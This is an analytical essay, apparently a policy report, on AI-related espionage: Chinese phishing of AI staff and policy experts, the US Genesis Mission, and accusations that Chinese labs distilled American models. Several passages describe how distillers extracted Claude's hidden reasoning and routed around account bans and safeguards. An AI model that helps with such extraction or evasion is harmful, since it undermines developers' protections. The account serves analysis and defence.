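President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, calling for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order put the Department of Energy in charge of a platform that would connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI models for research. Trump said America was in a race for technological dominance, but the programme's goals were scientific and did not include building AGI.

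The commission's recommendation may have made the comparison more familiar, but it is an obvious one for the Department of Energy, whose laboratories grew out of the original Manhattan Project. Those laboratories were also already working with AI companies. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, a CSIS paper by Jacob Wentz, notes that Los Alamos was running OpenAI's reasoning models on a supercomputer and that Congress had given the department $150 million through 2026 to work with industry on AI models. That is 0.15% of what one year of a Manhattan-sized project would cost today. A foreign intelligence service that compared the budget with the rhetoric would see that the funding was far smaller than the rhetoric implied.

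A government programme is still a stronger signal than a recommendation, because officials who assign laboratories, staff and computers to a task give up other uses for them. Spies can also learn where to look from the Genesis Mission, which names a department and a network of laboratories. However, the order required vetting of users and compliance with federal rules on classification, supply chains and cybersecurity. The commission's recommendation included no such requirements.

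Wentz thinks that partnerships between AI companies and nuclear weapons laboratories may deter some thieves. An intruder who only wants commercial secrets could end up on a network close to nuclear work, where American officials might mistake him for a nuclear spy and retaliate much more harshly than they would over a stolen algorithm. That risk raises *c* in the model of a spy's choice.

The same partnerships give attackers more places to try. Wentz expects data to move between laboratories, companies and universities whose security varies, so a thief could steal it from the least secure partner without breaking into a weapons laboratory. He points to Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state that has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to reach valuable data. An intrusion near nuclear systems could also yield two kinds of secret at once, which raises *V*.

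Here is how both effects could work together, with invented numbers:

| Target | *p* | *V* | *c* | *pV* − *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company before the partnership | 0.4 | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Weapons laboratory in the partnership | 0.2 | 150 | 30 | 0 |
| University that shares some of the data | 0.6 | 60 | 5 | 31 |

The weapons laboratory is no longer worth attacking, but a thief now gains slightly more than before by targeting the university. Deterrence at one site helps only if the other partners are also hard to steal from or don't hold the valuable material. Wentz therefore wants strict checks on who can join the shared data platform and wants the most sensitive data to stay inside the laboratories. He also recommends that the government treat leading AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would entitle them to more help against state-backed attackers.

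Wentz's claim about deterrence is the weaker half of his argument. Soviet agents worked inside Los Alamos during the war, so nuclear secrets attracted spies willing to accept the risk. A network's closeness to nuclear work can also deter only attackers who know about it, and Wentz himself stresses how blurred the boundaries are. The threat of retaliation probably discourages contractors and criminals more than it does a leading state service. He offers no data on attacks before and after a partnership. He also reports that Chinese services and others were already targeting American AI firms, so later attacks on the laboratories' partners would not by themselves show that the Genesis Mission had attracted them.

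### "Super intelligence" in the autumn of 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a grander term than AGI. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Five days later Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Putting the country's top intelligence official in charge is a fairly direct signal to foreign audiences that Washington regards AI as a security matter. Signing the accord did not itself make the companies more secure, though it may improve security if auditors find weaknesses that the companies then fix.

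The term soon appeared in export policy. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely, through data centres in countries such as Malaysia. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) links to the announcement, whose heading apparently refers to remote access to "American super intelligence" technology. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, but the rule extends familiar controls on chips that anyone with the right licence can buy now. A Chinese official who took the phrase literally might think that Washington expected to build such a system soon.

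The commission's own language had become more ordinary. Schriver was now its chair and Kuiken its vice chair, but Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a summary of the November 2026 report, mentions no AGI programme among the main proposals. The commission wanted independent security checks before Americans used Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure or with sensitive data. It also wanted exporters to certify that selling advanced AI chips to China would not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needed. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reports the commission's finding that the Chinese armed forces were actively seeking Nvidia's best chips.

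An earlier working paper, USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), suggests why the emphasis may have moved. It repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but argues that China could gain an advantage by running open models in its factories and collecting the data they produce, even if American controls limited its supply of training chips. This is much closer to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's account of Chinese policy than to Helberg's idea of a race. If the paper is right, a rival's progress depends less on stealing the most advanced American model than the Manhattan comparison implies.

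After a summit between Trump and Xi in September, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing said it valued the American use of the term, according to Reuters, but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement. Chinese diplomats evidently wanted the talks but were less keen on the label.

Talks could reduce spying that comes from fear, because a government that can ask about an alarming event has less need to break in to find out. They would do little to discourage an intelligence service that wants the model weights. They could even lead to more spying, since each side will want to check what the other has told it. Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* quotes the commission's finding that Chinese cyber operations against American infrastructure continued while Beijing managed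 its relations with Washington. That finding covers infrastructure such as power and communications networks, and it comes from a body that has long been suspicious of China, so it doesn't show whether the new channel affected spying on AI labs. The channel was also only weeks old when the report came out.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, and American policy has since become harder to interpret. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress around the start of December that his company had broken no trade laws, after allegations that billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips had reached China. Trump had said he felt strongly that Huang should return to the job from which Nvidia's board had removed him. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), published on 2 December, presents a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing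 them firmly, but concludes that a middle course is more likely. A Chinese intelligence service trying to learn which course the US will take would do better to target officials at the White House and the Commerce Department than engineers at an AI lab.

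## Phishing of American AI staff and policy experts, 2024 and 2026

The email security company Proofpoint has documented phishing campaigns by hackers with apparent links to China. One in May 2024 targeted people connected to AI labs, and several in 2026 targeted people who advise on AI policy. The approximate dates are public, so these campaigns allow a more direct check than most on whether spying follows American announcements about AI.

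### The approach to OpenAI's staff

In May 2024, fewer than ten people received an email from someone who claimed to be having trouble with an AI tool at work. An attached file supposedly contained the details, but opening it would have given the sender control of the recipient's computer. Proofpoint, which named the sender UNK_SweetSpecter, found that all the recipients appeared to have a direct connection to one leading American AI organization. The sender wanted to reach "technical personnel" and was interested in a particular piece of software. Proofpoint concluded that the sender was probably seeking non-public information about generative AI. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* describes such narrow targeting as rare.

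Proofpoint did not name the organization. OpenAI identified itself as a target nearly five months later, on 9 October, according to Fiegerman (2024), in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*. According to OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), a "credible source" warned the company in May that the group was emailing some employees at their work and personal addresses. OpenAI contacted those employees and found that its existing controls had kept the emails out of their work accounts. It said the attempts on both work and personal accounts were unsuccessful, but explained only how it had stopped the emails to work accounts.

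The attribution to China is plausible but not firm. Proofpoint relied on traces of Chinese in the group's earlier campaigns and had no further intelligence to support it. It also could not link the emails to a specific state objective with high confidence. OpenAI described a "suspected China-based adversary" based on its source's assessment. Proofpoint supplied the image of the email in OpenAI's report, so the two accounts are probably not independent.

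The group also seems to have been a general-purpose team. OpenAI found ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure, and their users had asked for help with attacking a car manufacturer's systems and rewording a job recruitment message. Earlier reports described the group targeting political bodies in the Middle East, Africa and Asia, and Proofpoint had seen it approach an American telecoms company and an international media organization. It could have been a contractor working for several customers or a state unit with a new assignment, but neither company published evidence that would show which.

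### The Reuters report of 8 May

Proofpoint noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters story of 8 May, *US eyes curbs on China's access to AI software* (2024), which reported that the Commerce Department was considering limits on exports of the most advanced closed AI models. Proofpoint suggested that if Chinese organizations could not get the technology openly, hackers might target people who had access to it.

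The story almost certainly did not set off the campaign, although that reasoning is sensible. Proofpoint lists 8 May as the day it first observed most of the malicious files and the internet domain that controlled them. If the story were the trigger, someone would have had to read it, choose a handful of people with links to one lab, write a convincing email and set up the domain, all within hours. The files may also have existed for some time before Proofpoint saw them. The malware's internal version number, 2024.2, does not help date the preparations, because it might refer to February or just to the second version that year. One file was in circulation by February 2022, but that does not help either, because other hackers had used it too.

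Chinese officials had reasons to worry about losing access to American AI before the Reuters story. Reuters noted that Washington had been restricting sales of advanced chips to China for two years. In December 2023 Alan Estevez, who oversaw export policy at the Commerce Department, said publicly that the department was considering options for regulating exports of open-source language models. The plan Reuters described was preliminary, and American companies could still sell their closed models to almost anyone. So Proofpoint may be right that restrictions encourage theft, even though this story came too late to have prompted this phishing.

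The emails went out before Aschenbrenner published his essays in June 2024 and before the congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI that November, so neither of these well-known American statements could have led the group to target OpenAI's staff. Earlier hawkish framing, including the speeches that accompanied the chip controls, could still have had an effect. But the explanation Proofpoint offered concerns what Washington might withhold from China, not how American politicians talked about AI.

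It is easy to find a coincidence of this kind. Suppose that newsworthy announcements about AI and China arrive at random, at an average rate of *λ* per week. The chance that at least one falls in the *t* weeks before an attack is

$$1-e^{-\lambda t}$$

If announcements come at random and average one a week, the chance that at least one falls in a given two-week window is about 86%. An analyst who looks for a trigger after seeing an attack will therefore usually find one, even if the announcements had no influence on the attackers. A fair test would involve choosing the announcements first and then checking whether attacks were more common after them than at other times.

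### Impostors in AI policy

The 2026 campaigns targeted policy experts. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) attributes them to TA419, a group it describes as aligned with China. In February, the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and wrote to an AI policy analyst at an American think tank. Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* gives the subject line as "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude". *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) describes the American military's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as highly controversial at the time.

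From 8 July the group posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House's science policy office, and later as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist who also works on foreign policy. Some emails invited the recipient to join a fictitious "AI Policy Advisory Committee". Others asked for contributions to a Senate committee's report on AI export controls and supply chains. The group sent anyone who replied a link to a fake sign-in page, hoping to get into their cloud account.

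Fewer than ten people at a handful of organizations received these approaches, according to a Reuters story on KSL, an American news site. Proofpoint did not name the recipients, but Reuters identified one as Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a research centre. Engler thought the invitation from "Parker" felt "slightly, nebulously off" and discovered the deception by checking with others in the field. Otto notes that Proofpoint did not say whether the group got into anyone's account.

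The targets included experts on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. Proofpoint thought the choice of targets suggested "an intelligence interest in U.S. policymaking rather than technology theft alone". Few such experts can access a lab's model weights, but they may know which restrictions officials are considering or how a lab is getting on with the Pentagon. Their email could be more useful than an engineer's to a government trying to anticipate the next export rule.

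The choice of recipient is better evidence of what the group wanted than the subject line. Attackers choose topics partly to get a reply. The users of the SweetSpecter accounts had asked ChatGPT which themes would interest government employees, and TA419 could have picked the military use of Claude for the same reason. Anyone who got into the analyst's account could then have searched it for material on any subject.

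The controversy may still have helped the attackers by giving a stranger a believable reason to write. In the simple model of a spy's choice, this would raise *p*, the chance of success, even if the value of the material stayed the same. Political debate about AI also produces committees, consultations and reports that an impostor can imitate. Unlike the attraction hypothesis, this explanation doesn't require the rival to learn anything. If the target were an education expert, a debate about AI and schools might work just as well as one about AI and war.

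### Did the spying spread from engineers to policy experts?

SweetSpecter and TA419 are different groups as far as anyone has shown, and either could have had the same interests all along. The two episodes therefore don't show that spies' interests expanded from the technology to policy as AI became more political. Their targets also differed less than it appears, since Proofpoint said that the organizations targeted in 2024 included some in academia and government.

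TA419 had been sending such emails to think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025. Mark Kelly, the Proofpoint analyst who studied the group, described its approaches to AI policy experts as an extension of its existing remit in ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*. The group had also registered web addresses resembling those of the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, and Japan's defence minister.

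Political attention to AI could still have widened the targeting. As officials and generals argue more about AI, experts on defence and foreign policy write more about it, and a group already assigned to those experts will find emails about AI in their inboxes. It may then look for colleagues who know more, even if no government has made AI a higher priority for collection. If this happened here, presenting AI as a security matter exposed policy experts to spies who were already watching the security field, which is a smaller effect than attracting new spies.

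According to the Reuters story, Proofpoint identified the group from the malware, the infrastructure and the match between the targets and known Chinese intelligence priorities. Using the campaign as evidence of those priorities would therefore be partly circular. Otto adds that Proofpoint did not directly link the activity to the Chinese government, which denies conducting cyber espionage.

A similar episode in trade policy suggests that AI may not be a special case. In July and August 2025 another group, TA415, posed as the chair of the House committee on competition with China and as the US-China Business Council. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it mostly approached people who worked on relations with China, trade and economic policy. SecurityWeek quotes Proofpoint as calling the timing "particularly noteworthy" given developments in relations between the two countries. Trade policy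 attracted spies without a government effort like the Manhattan Project, so an active dispute between Washington and Beijing may be enough to make experts on the subject targets.

Policy experts also receive such approaches from other countries. The law firm Paul Hastings notes that Iranian hackers routinely pose as journalists or scholars, and that North Korean hackers have posed as reporters to reach think tanks and academics. An AI policy expert in Washington might therefore have received a few deceptive invitations in 2026 even if nobody had called AI a matter of national survival.

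The defences that AI labs and the government have been building would not have protected most of these people. Anthropic's rule that two employees must approve access to model weights does not protect a university researcher. Trump's June 2026 memorandum offered help to AI companies, but TA419 approached people at think tanks, universities and law firms. Some of the protection they need is inexpensive. Proofpoint recommends sign-in methods that resist phishing, such as passkeys, and checking unexpected invitations through another channel, as Engler did.

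### What it would take to establish a trend

Proofpoint's view of both episodes is limited because it can inspect mainly its own customers' email. Yahoo's security team helped it in 2024, but there are still many accounts that neither company can see. *Tall Tales* (2026), by Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group that investigates digital attacks on civil society, examines a set of China-linked phishing emails that used the same infrastructure against varied targets. Proofpoint had documented the same activity but had seen it aimed at other organizations, so either report alone would have given readers an incomplete idea of what the attackers wanted.

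The public record also depends on whether and when security companies publish what they find. Proofpoint reported the 2024 campaign in the month it took place, but at least seven months passed between TA419's February email and the report on that group. A graph of attacks by date of publication would place both the February and July emails in October 2026. Reports about AI also attract a lot of press attention now, so security companies have more reason to investigate and write up an email about Claude than they did a few years ago.

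A better test would count attempts by the date the attackers made them, including failures, and use the same group of email accounts and the same rules for identifying attackers throughout. It would also need a comparison industry. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the detected attacks on AI organizations before and after a set of hawkish statements, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the equivalent numbers for the other industry, the relative change is

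$$R=\frac{A_2/A_1}{C_2/C_1}$$

Suppose attacks on AI rise from 10 to 30 and attacks on the other industry rise from 20 to 40. Attacks on AI have tripled, but *R* is only 1.5 because some of the rise is common to both industries. If a security company doubled its staff and so detected twice as many attacks in both industries, *R* would not change. But if it assigned the extra staff only to AI, *R* would be misleadingly high.

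Semiconductors have plenty of data but are an awkward industry to use as a comparison. Proofpoint regularly sees groups aligned with China targeting chip companies, and OpenAI (2025) banned accounts connected with phishing of Taiwan's semiconductor sector. But politicians have presented chips as a security matter too, so hawkish framing could raise both counts and leave *R* near 1. An industry that China values but American politicians argue about less, perhaps medical equipment, would be a better comparison. Even then, a high *R* could reflect the growing value of AI models rather than hawkish framing, so researchers would need to look at many statements, including some made when no lab had just released a major model.

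Dated tasking documents could answer the question more directly, as they could have for the KGB and missile defence, by showing whether and when AI policy experts or lab staff became higher priorities. Such documents could come from a contractor as well as a ministry. According to SecurityWeek, TA415 works as a private government contractor under the company name Chengdu 404, so its customers presumably have to tell it what they want. A series of orders from before and after a prominent American statement would show whether the requests had changed, though learning why might require the officials' own correspondence.

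## American accusations of model copying in 2026

A Chinese company can learn a good deal from an American AI model by asking it questions and training its own model on the answers, without phishing anyone. AI companies routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. In 2026 Anthropic and then the US government accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an enormous scale, and described the copying as a national security problem. The published numbers for the alleged copying rose steeply between February and September, but that rise alone doesn't show that the accusations failed to stop the copying or encouraged it.

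### What a distiller gets

Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. For each prompt *x*, the teacher returns an answer *y*, which is a series of words and word fragments *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. The student's developer then adjusts the student's own weights, *θ*, to reduce

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

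Here *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the student assigns to the next piece of the teacher's answer, given the prompt and the pieces before it. *L* falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

The formula does not include the teacher's weights, so a student can differ from its teacher in size and design. The student improves mostly on the kinds of task that the prompts cover, though better reasoning may carry over to others. Someone who stole Claude's weights would get all of its abilities, including those that nobody had thought to ask about. Distillers get only an imitation, and they need a decent model and many chips to make it. They also have to start again when the teacher's developer releases a better model.

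Many recent models work through a problem in writing before they reply. These reasoning traces are valuable training material because they show how a model reached its answer as well as the answer itself, so AI companies usually hide or summarize them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek worked around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out.

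DeepSeek and another Chinese lab, Moonshot, later recovered the hidden reasoning traces themselves, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Claude's reply contained a coded reference to its reasoning instead of the full text. The labs saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the text. Although the labs did not get Claude's weights, they took something Anthropic had withheld, which makes this closer to theft than asking questions is.

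### From terms of service to national security

American complaints about distillation began well before 2026. According to Just Security, in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

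On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs used proxy services that resell it. This appeared to breach Anthropic's terms of service, but the company argued that it was also a security threat, because a copied model would probably lack safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons, and Chinese labs could pass its abilities to China's armed forces and intelligence services. Anthropic also said that copying undermined American export controls on chips and made them look ineffective.

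Anthropic competes with the labs it accused, so it had a commercial reason to make the argument. The post was hawkish because it was partly about preserving America's lead. But Anthropic did not claim that the country's survival was at stake, so the post was not a full securitizing move by the 1998 definition.

The White House took up the complaint on 23 April in a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, WYSU (2026) reported. According to a summary from Fudan University in Shanghai, he called for companies and the government to share information and coordinate defences, and proposed exploring ways to hold the foreign actors responsible. The State Department also sent a cable asking American diplomats around the world to raise the matter with their counterparts, according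 to TechRadar. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) welcomed "a little governmental fist-shaking" but doubted that it would frighten China's labs.

In June, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 model. That month, Anthropic also accused Alibaba of distillation, in a letter that called Alibaba's campaign the largest known attack of this kind on Anthropic. Reuters saw the letter, and Global Times' *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* relayed the accusation.

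On 8 September, the NSA (the country's main signals intelligence agency), CISA (which helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory came within seven months of a company's complaint about its customers. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of using it maliciously since at least late 2024. They call copying the core of these companies' development strategy. They also warned that better Chinese models could strengthen China's military and its cyberattacks, according to Asianet Newsable's *US agencies warn of China's 'industrial-scale' AI data extraction*.

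### What the agencies alleged about Beijing

The advisory says that the six companies copied American models "Likely with Chinese government awareness", and later that China's AI sector turned to distillation "Likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". Neither phrase means that officials ordered the copying, paid for it or received the results. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses the difference between awareness and direction. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies inferred even awareness rather than documenting it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* paraphrases the allegation more strongly, saying that Beijing's leaders tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it.

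Chinese officials may well have known about the campaigns, but that would reveal little, because they could have read about them in the newspapers from February 2026 at the latest.

The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but it also says R1 was released in early 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of the copied data, but SecureWorld points out that they give no independent accounting.

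The advisory is also not fully independent of Anthropic's reports. For example, it repeats a finding Anthropic published in February, that MiniMax redirected its copying to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The agencies may have checked this against other evidence, but its inclusion in the advisory is not by itself independent confirmation.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 9 September as groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry's spokesperson described distillation as a common and essentially neutral practice and accused Washington of double standards, saying that American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models.

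That comparison is weak, because the Chinese models are open to companies worldwide, which can use them without creating thousands of false identities. The ministry responded to the charge of broken terms of service by saying that some American companies were abusing their dominant position by imposing overly broad geographic restrictions. American companies may well have commercial reasons for such restrictions, and the restrictions do not excuse the stolen credit cards and access keys that Anthropic says the proxy services often used. The Chinese labs may have bought access from the thieves rather than stealing the cards and keys themselves.

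The accusation of double standards is stronger when it concerns how American companies obtained their own training data. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who said it had used their books without permission, and other AI companies face similar lawsuits.

The ministry also objected to the involvement of security agencies. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* quotes its complaint that the United States was "binding the interests of individual companies and capital to national security". A securitization scholar might make the same observation, but the ministry has an interest in the outcome. The ministry said China was willing to discuss AI with the United States but would take "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

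### How much copying helps

Outsiders do not know how much of Chinese labs' progress depends on distillation. Measuring this directly would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, and none of the accused labs has published such a comparison. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the labs had collected. This supports the claim that copying can help a lot, but Anthropic is a party to the dispute and gave no figures that would let others check the size of the gain.

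Observers outside the labs mostly think distillation matters but disagree about how much. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called theft through distillation "part of the reason" for the rapid progress of Chinese models. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues that Chinese developers lock in gains each time they distill a new generation of American models, and that this is especially dangerous as AI starts to speed up AI research. Neither goes as far as the advisory, which infers from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the companies' "critical core". The scale shows that the companies thought the answers were worth collecting, but a company can collect a lot of data and improve its models only modestly.

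Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, was more reassuring on the day the advisory came out. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". He is right that a lab that only copies will stay behind the model it copies. But the accused labs also do their own research, so a lab could use distillation to catch up on coding, for example, and use the chips it saved to work on something new. Bessent's point and CNAS's worry about locked-in gains can both be correct as long as the American lead is small and valuable.

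### Did the accusations backfire?

In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of further campaigns and gave separate counts for five of them. The daily averages below are each count divided by the number of days in its period, assuming that the May to July counts cover all 92 days.

| Lab | February report | September report | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
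| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | – | – |
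| SenseTime | not named | no count | – | – |

The 16 million exchanges reported in February were attributed to three companies and the 151 million reported in September to a fourth, so the ninefold rise between the headline figures does not measure growth in any one company's copying. DeepSeek and Moonshot appear in both reports, and both of their counts rose, DeepSeek's about eightyfold. But Anthropic did not say how long the February campaigns had lasted, so nobody can calculate how much faster either lab was copying by the summer.

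The kind of traffic Anthropic was counting also changed. By July, DeepSeek and Moonshot were secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saving the replies, so part of the traffic came from ordinary people who thought they were using a Chinese model. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already copied. Anthropic had strengthened its detection software and put more effort into tracing groups of accounts to a single organization, which would also raise the counts.

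Much of the increase is probably still real. Claude had improved, and a Chinese lab that wanted to sell a coding assistant had good reason to copy it. Commercial motives could also explain the timing of individual campaigns, without any speech or memorandum. MiniMax switched models within a day of an Anthropic release. Most of Xiaomi's copying from Claude began just as a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model was ending, when it had collected many user conversations to replay.

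The accusations do not appear to have stopped the copying. Anthropic's count for Alibaba runs into July, after the White House memorandum and the June letter. The accusations may still have deterred some copying, since nobody knows what the labs would have done without them.

The accusations could plausibly have backfired by showing labs what to hide. In February, Anthropic revealed that it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers through the technical data attached to their requests, and that it had noticed shared payment methods and synchronized traffic. The September advisory describes Chinese companies using intermediaries that automatically obscure such data, but it covers the period since late 2024, so they may have been doing this before Anthropic wrote about it.

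### Company engineers and state spies

The campaigns are weak evidence of what Chinese intelligence services prioritize. An Alibaba engineer who wants to improve Qwen, the company's own model, needs no instruction from the Ministry of State Security, and his employer pays for the accounts. The emails TA419 sent to American policy experts are closer to ordinary espionage, because the group sought private information with little obvious commercial use.

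The labs' carelessness with secrets is another reason to doubt that an intelligence service was directing them. One user of Moonshot's Kimi model, whom Anthropic thought likely to be affiliated with the Chinese armed forces, uploaded surveillance footage of a person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. Moonshot silently forwarded the user's requests to Claude. DeepSeek did the same with requests that contained working credentials for a Russian government database. A spy agency running these operations would surely have tried to keep such material from an American company.

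The state could still benefit from what the companies copied. Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes Chinese research on hiding distillation from a model's defences. The research shows interest in the method, and perhaps in its military use, but it does not show that the armed forces commissioned the commercial campaigns.

Distillation could affect espionage in another way, by serving as a substitute for it. If *W* is what a Chinese lab would gain from stolen weights and *D* is what it can already get by distillation, then theft adds only

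$$V = W - D$$

In an invented example where *W* is 100 and *D* is 60, stealing the weights adds 40. If American companies block most distillation and *D* falls to 20, stealing them adds 80. With a 40% chance of success, the expected value of an attempt before costs rises from 16 to 32. Good defences against copying could therefore make break-ins more attractive, much as Proofpoint suggested that export restrictions might. There is no public evidence yet that this has happened, but a lab that blocks distillation would be wise to check its defences against weight theft too.

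### What the accusations produced

Anthropic banned the accounts it caught, with mixed results. When it shut down a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Restrictions on the models themselves seem to have worked better. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up after safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

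Anthropic has since made Claude summarize its reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. It can also require users it finds suspicious to prove their identity. With Fable 5.1, it stopped new accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation to extract hidden reasoning. The security framing may have had little influence on these controls, since a company that sells access to its models would want to stop rivals from copying them anyway.

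The security framing probably contributed more to cooperation. According to Global Times, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun working together against Chinese copying. The White House memorandum and the advisory encouraged companies to share information, which matters because a proxy service can spread its requests across several providers. However, SecureWorld notes that the advisory did not specify who should organize the sharing or what legal protection competing companies would have if they took part.

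The advisory's most unusual recommendation is that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. The measure also depends on the distiller not noticing, and the agencies say in the same public advisory that Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

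The accusations drew Washington further into a dispute between companies without obliging American labs to protect their weights better. They also led the United States to threaten sanctions and China to threaten countermeasures. If either government carries out its threat, American models could become harder to access in China, which would increase the incentive to steal them.

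## Whether added protection outweighs added attacks: the debate over a single national project

Moving all of the most advanced American AI work into one government-backed project, guarded like a weapons laboratory, might be the most thorough way to protect it. It would also be the clearest possible signal that the United States considers AI decisive. The debate over a single project is therefore a useful case for weighing the attraction hypothesis against the protection hypothesis.

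### Fewer buildings to guard, more people trying to get in

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. The paper came out within weeks of the congressional commission's call for an AGI Manhattan Project. They define centralizing as either merging the existing AGI projects or shutting down all but the leading one.

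If nothing else changed, a single national project would be harder to steal from than several competing projects. It would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would also have more money than any one of the competing projects, and probably access to the government's best security.

A single project would need fewer security systems than several labs, but its number of employees and buildings would depend on how much work it did. If it grew bigger than all the separate labs combined would have been, it could give spies more ways in. Davidson and Hadshar also expect a single project to provoke more serious attacks, and sooner, which would leave less time to build defences.

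They don't think the government has to merge labs to protect them. It could provide strong security to several companies, or require it and let the companies pay, since anyone expecting enormous profits from AGI would have good reason to comply. They add that they are not security experts. Some readers doubted this part of the analysis, because a thief who finds several labs with similar models needs to get into only the least secure one, and every extra lab employs more people who might leak information. That objection is strongest when the labs have similar capabilities. If one lab is well ahead, a thief who robs a less secure rival gets an inferior model.

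Another critic questioned whether a single project would attract more attacks. A model with given abilities is worth the same to a thief no matter who built it, so better security should make theft less likely. On this view, centralizing could increase theft only by producing more capable models sooner. Whether it would do so is uncertain, because a single project would have more chips but also more bureaucracy, and it could stop to investigate a worrying result without falling behind an American competitor.

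Hadshar replied that deciding to centralize would itself make China try harder. It would signal that the American government was convinced AGI mattered more than anything else, and Chinese officials might conclude that their own government should commit too. They might also conclude that the United States meant to dominate. The critic thought neither reaction looked like rational self-interest, because China would be copying American enthusiasm or competing for the sake of it. The Forethought side then changed "incentive" to "motivation".

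A national project may itself raise Beijing's estimate of what AGI is worth. A government that can't measure that value has good reason to treat a costly decision by better-informed people as evidence of it. American officials would probably have seen unreleased models and classified assessments before they took over a profitable industry, so Beijing could infer something about both from the takeover. In the simple model of a spy's choice, *V* would rise although the weights had not changed. The rise would be small if Beijing was already sure that AGI was decisive, but Beijing might still take the project as a sign of American intentions.

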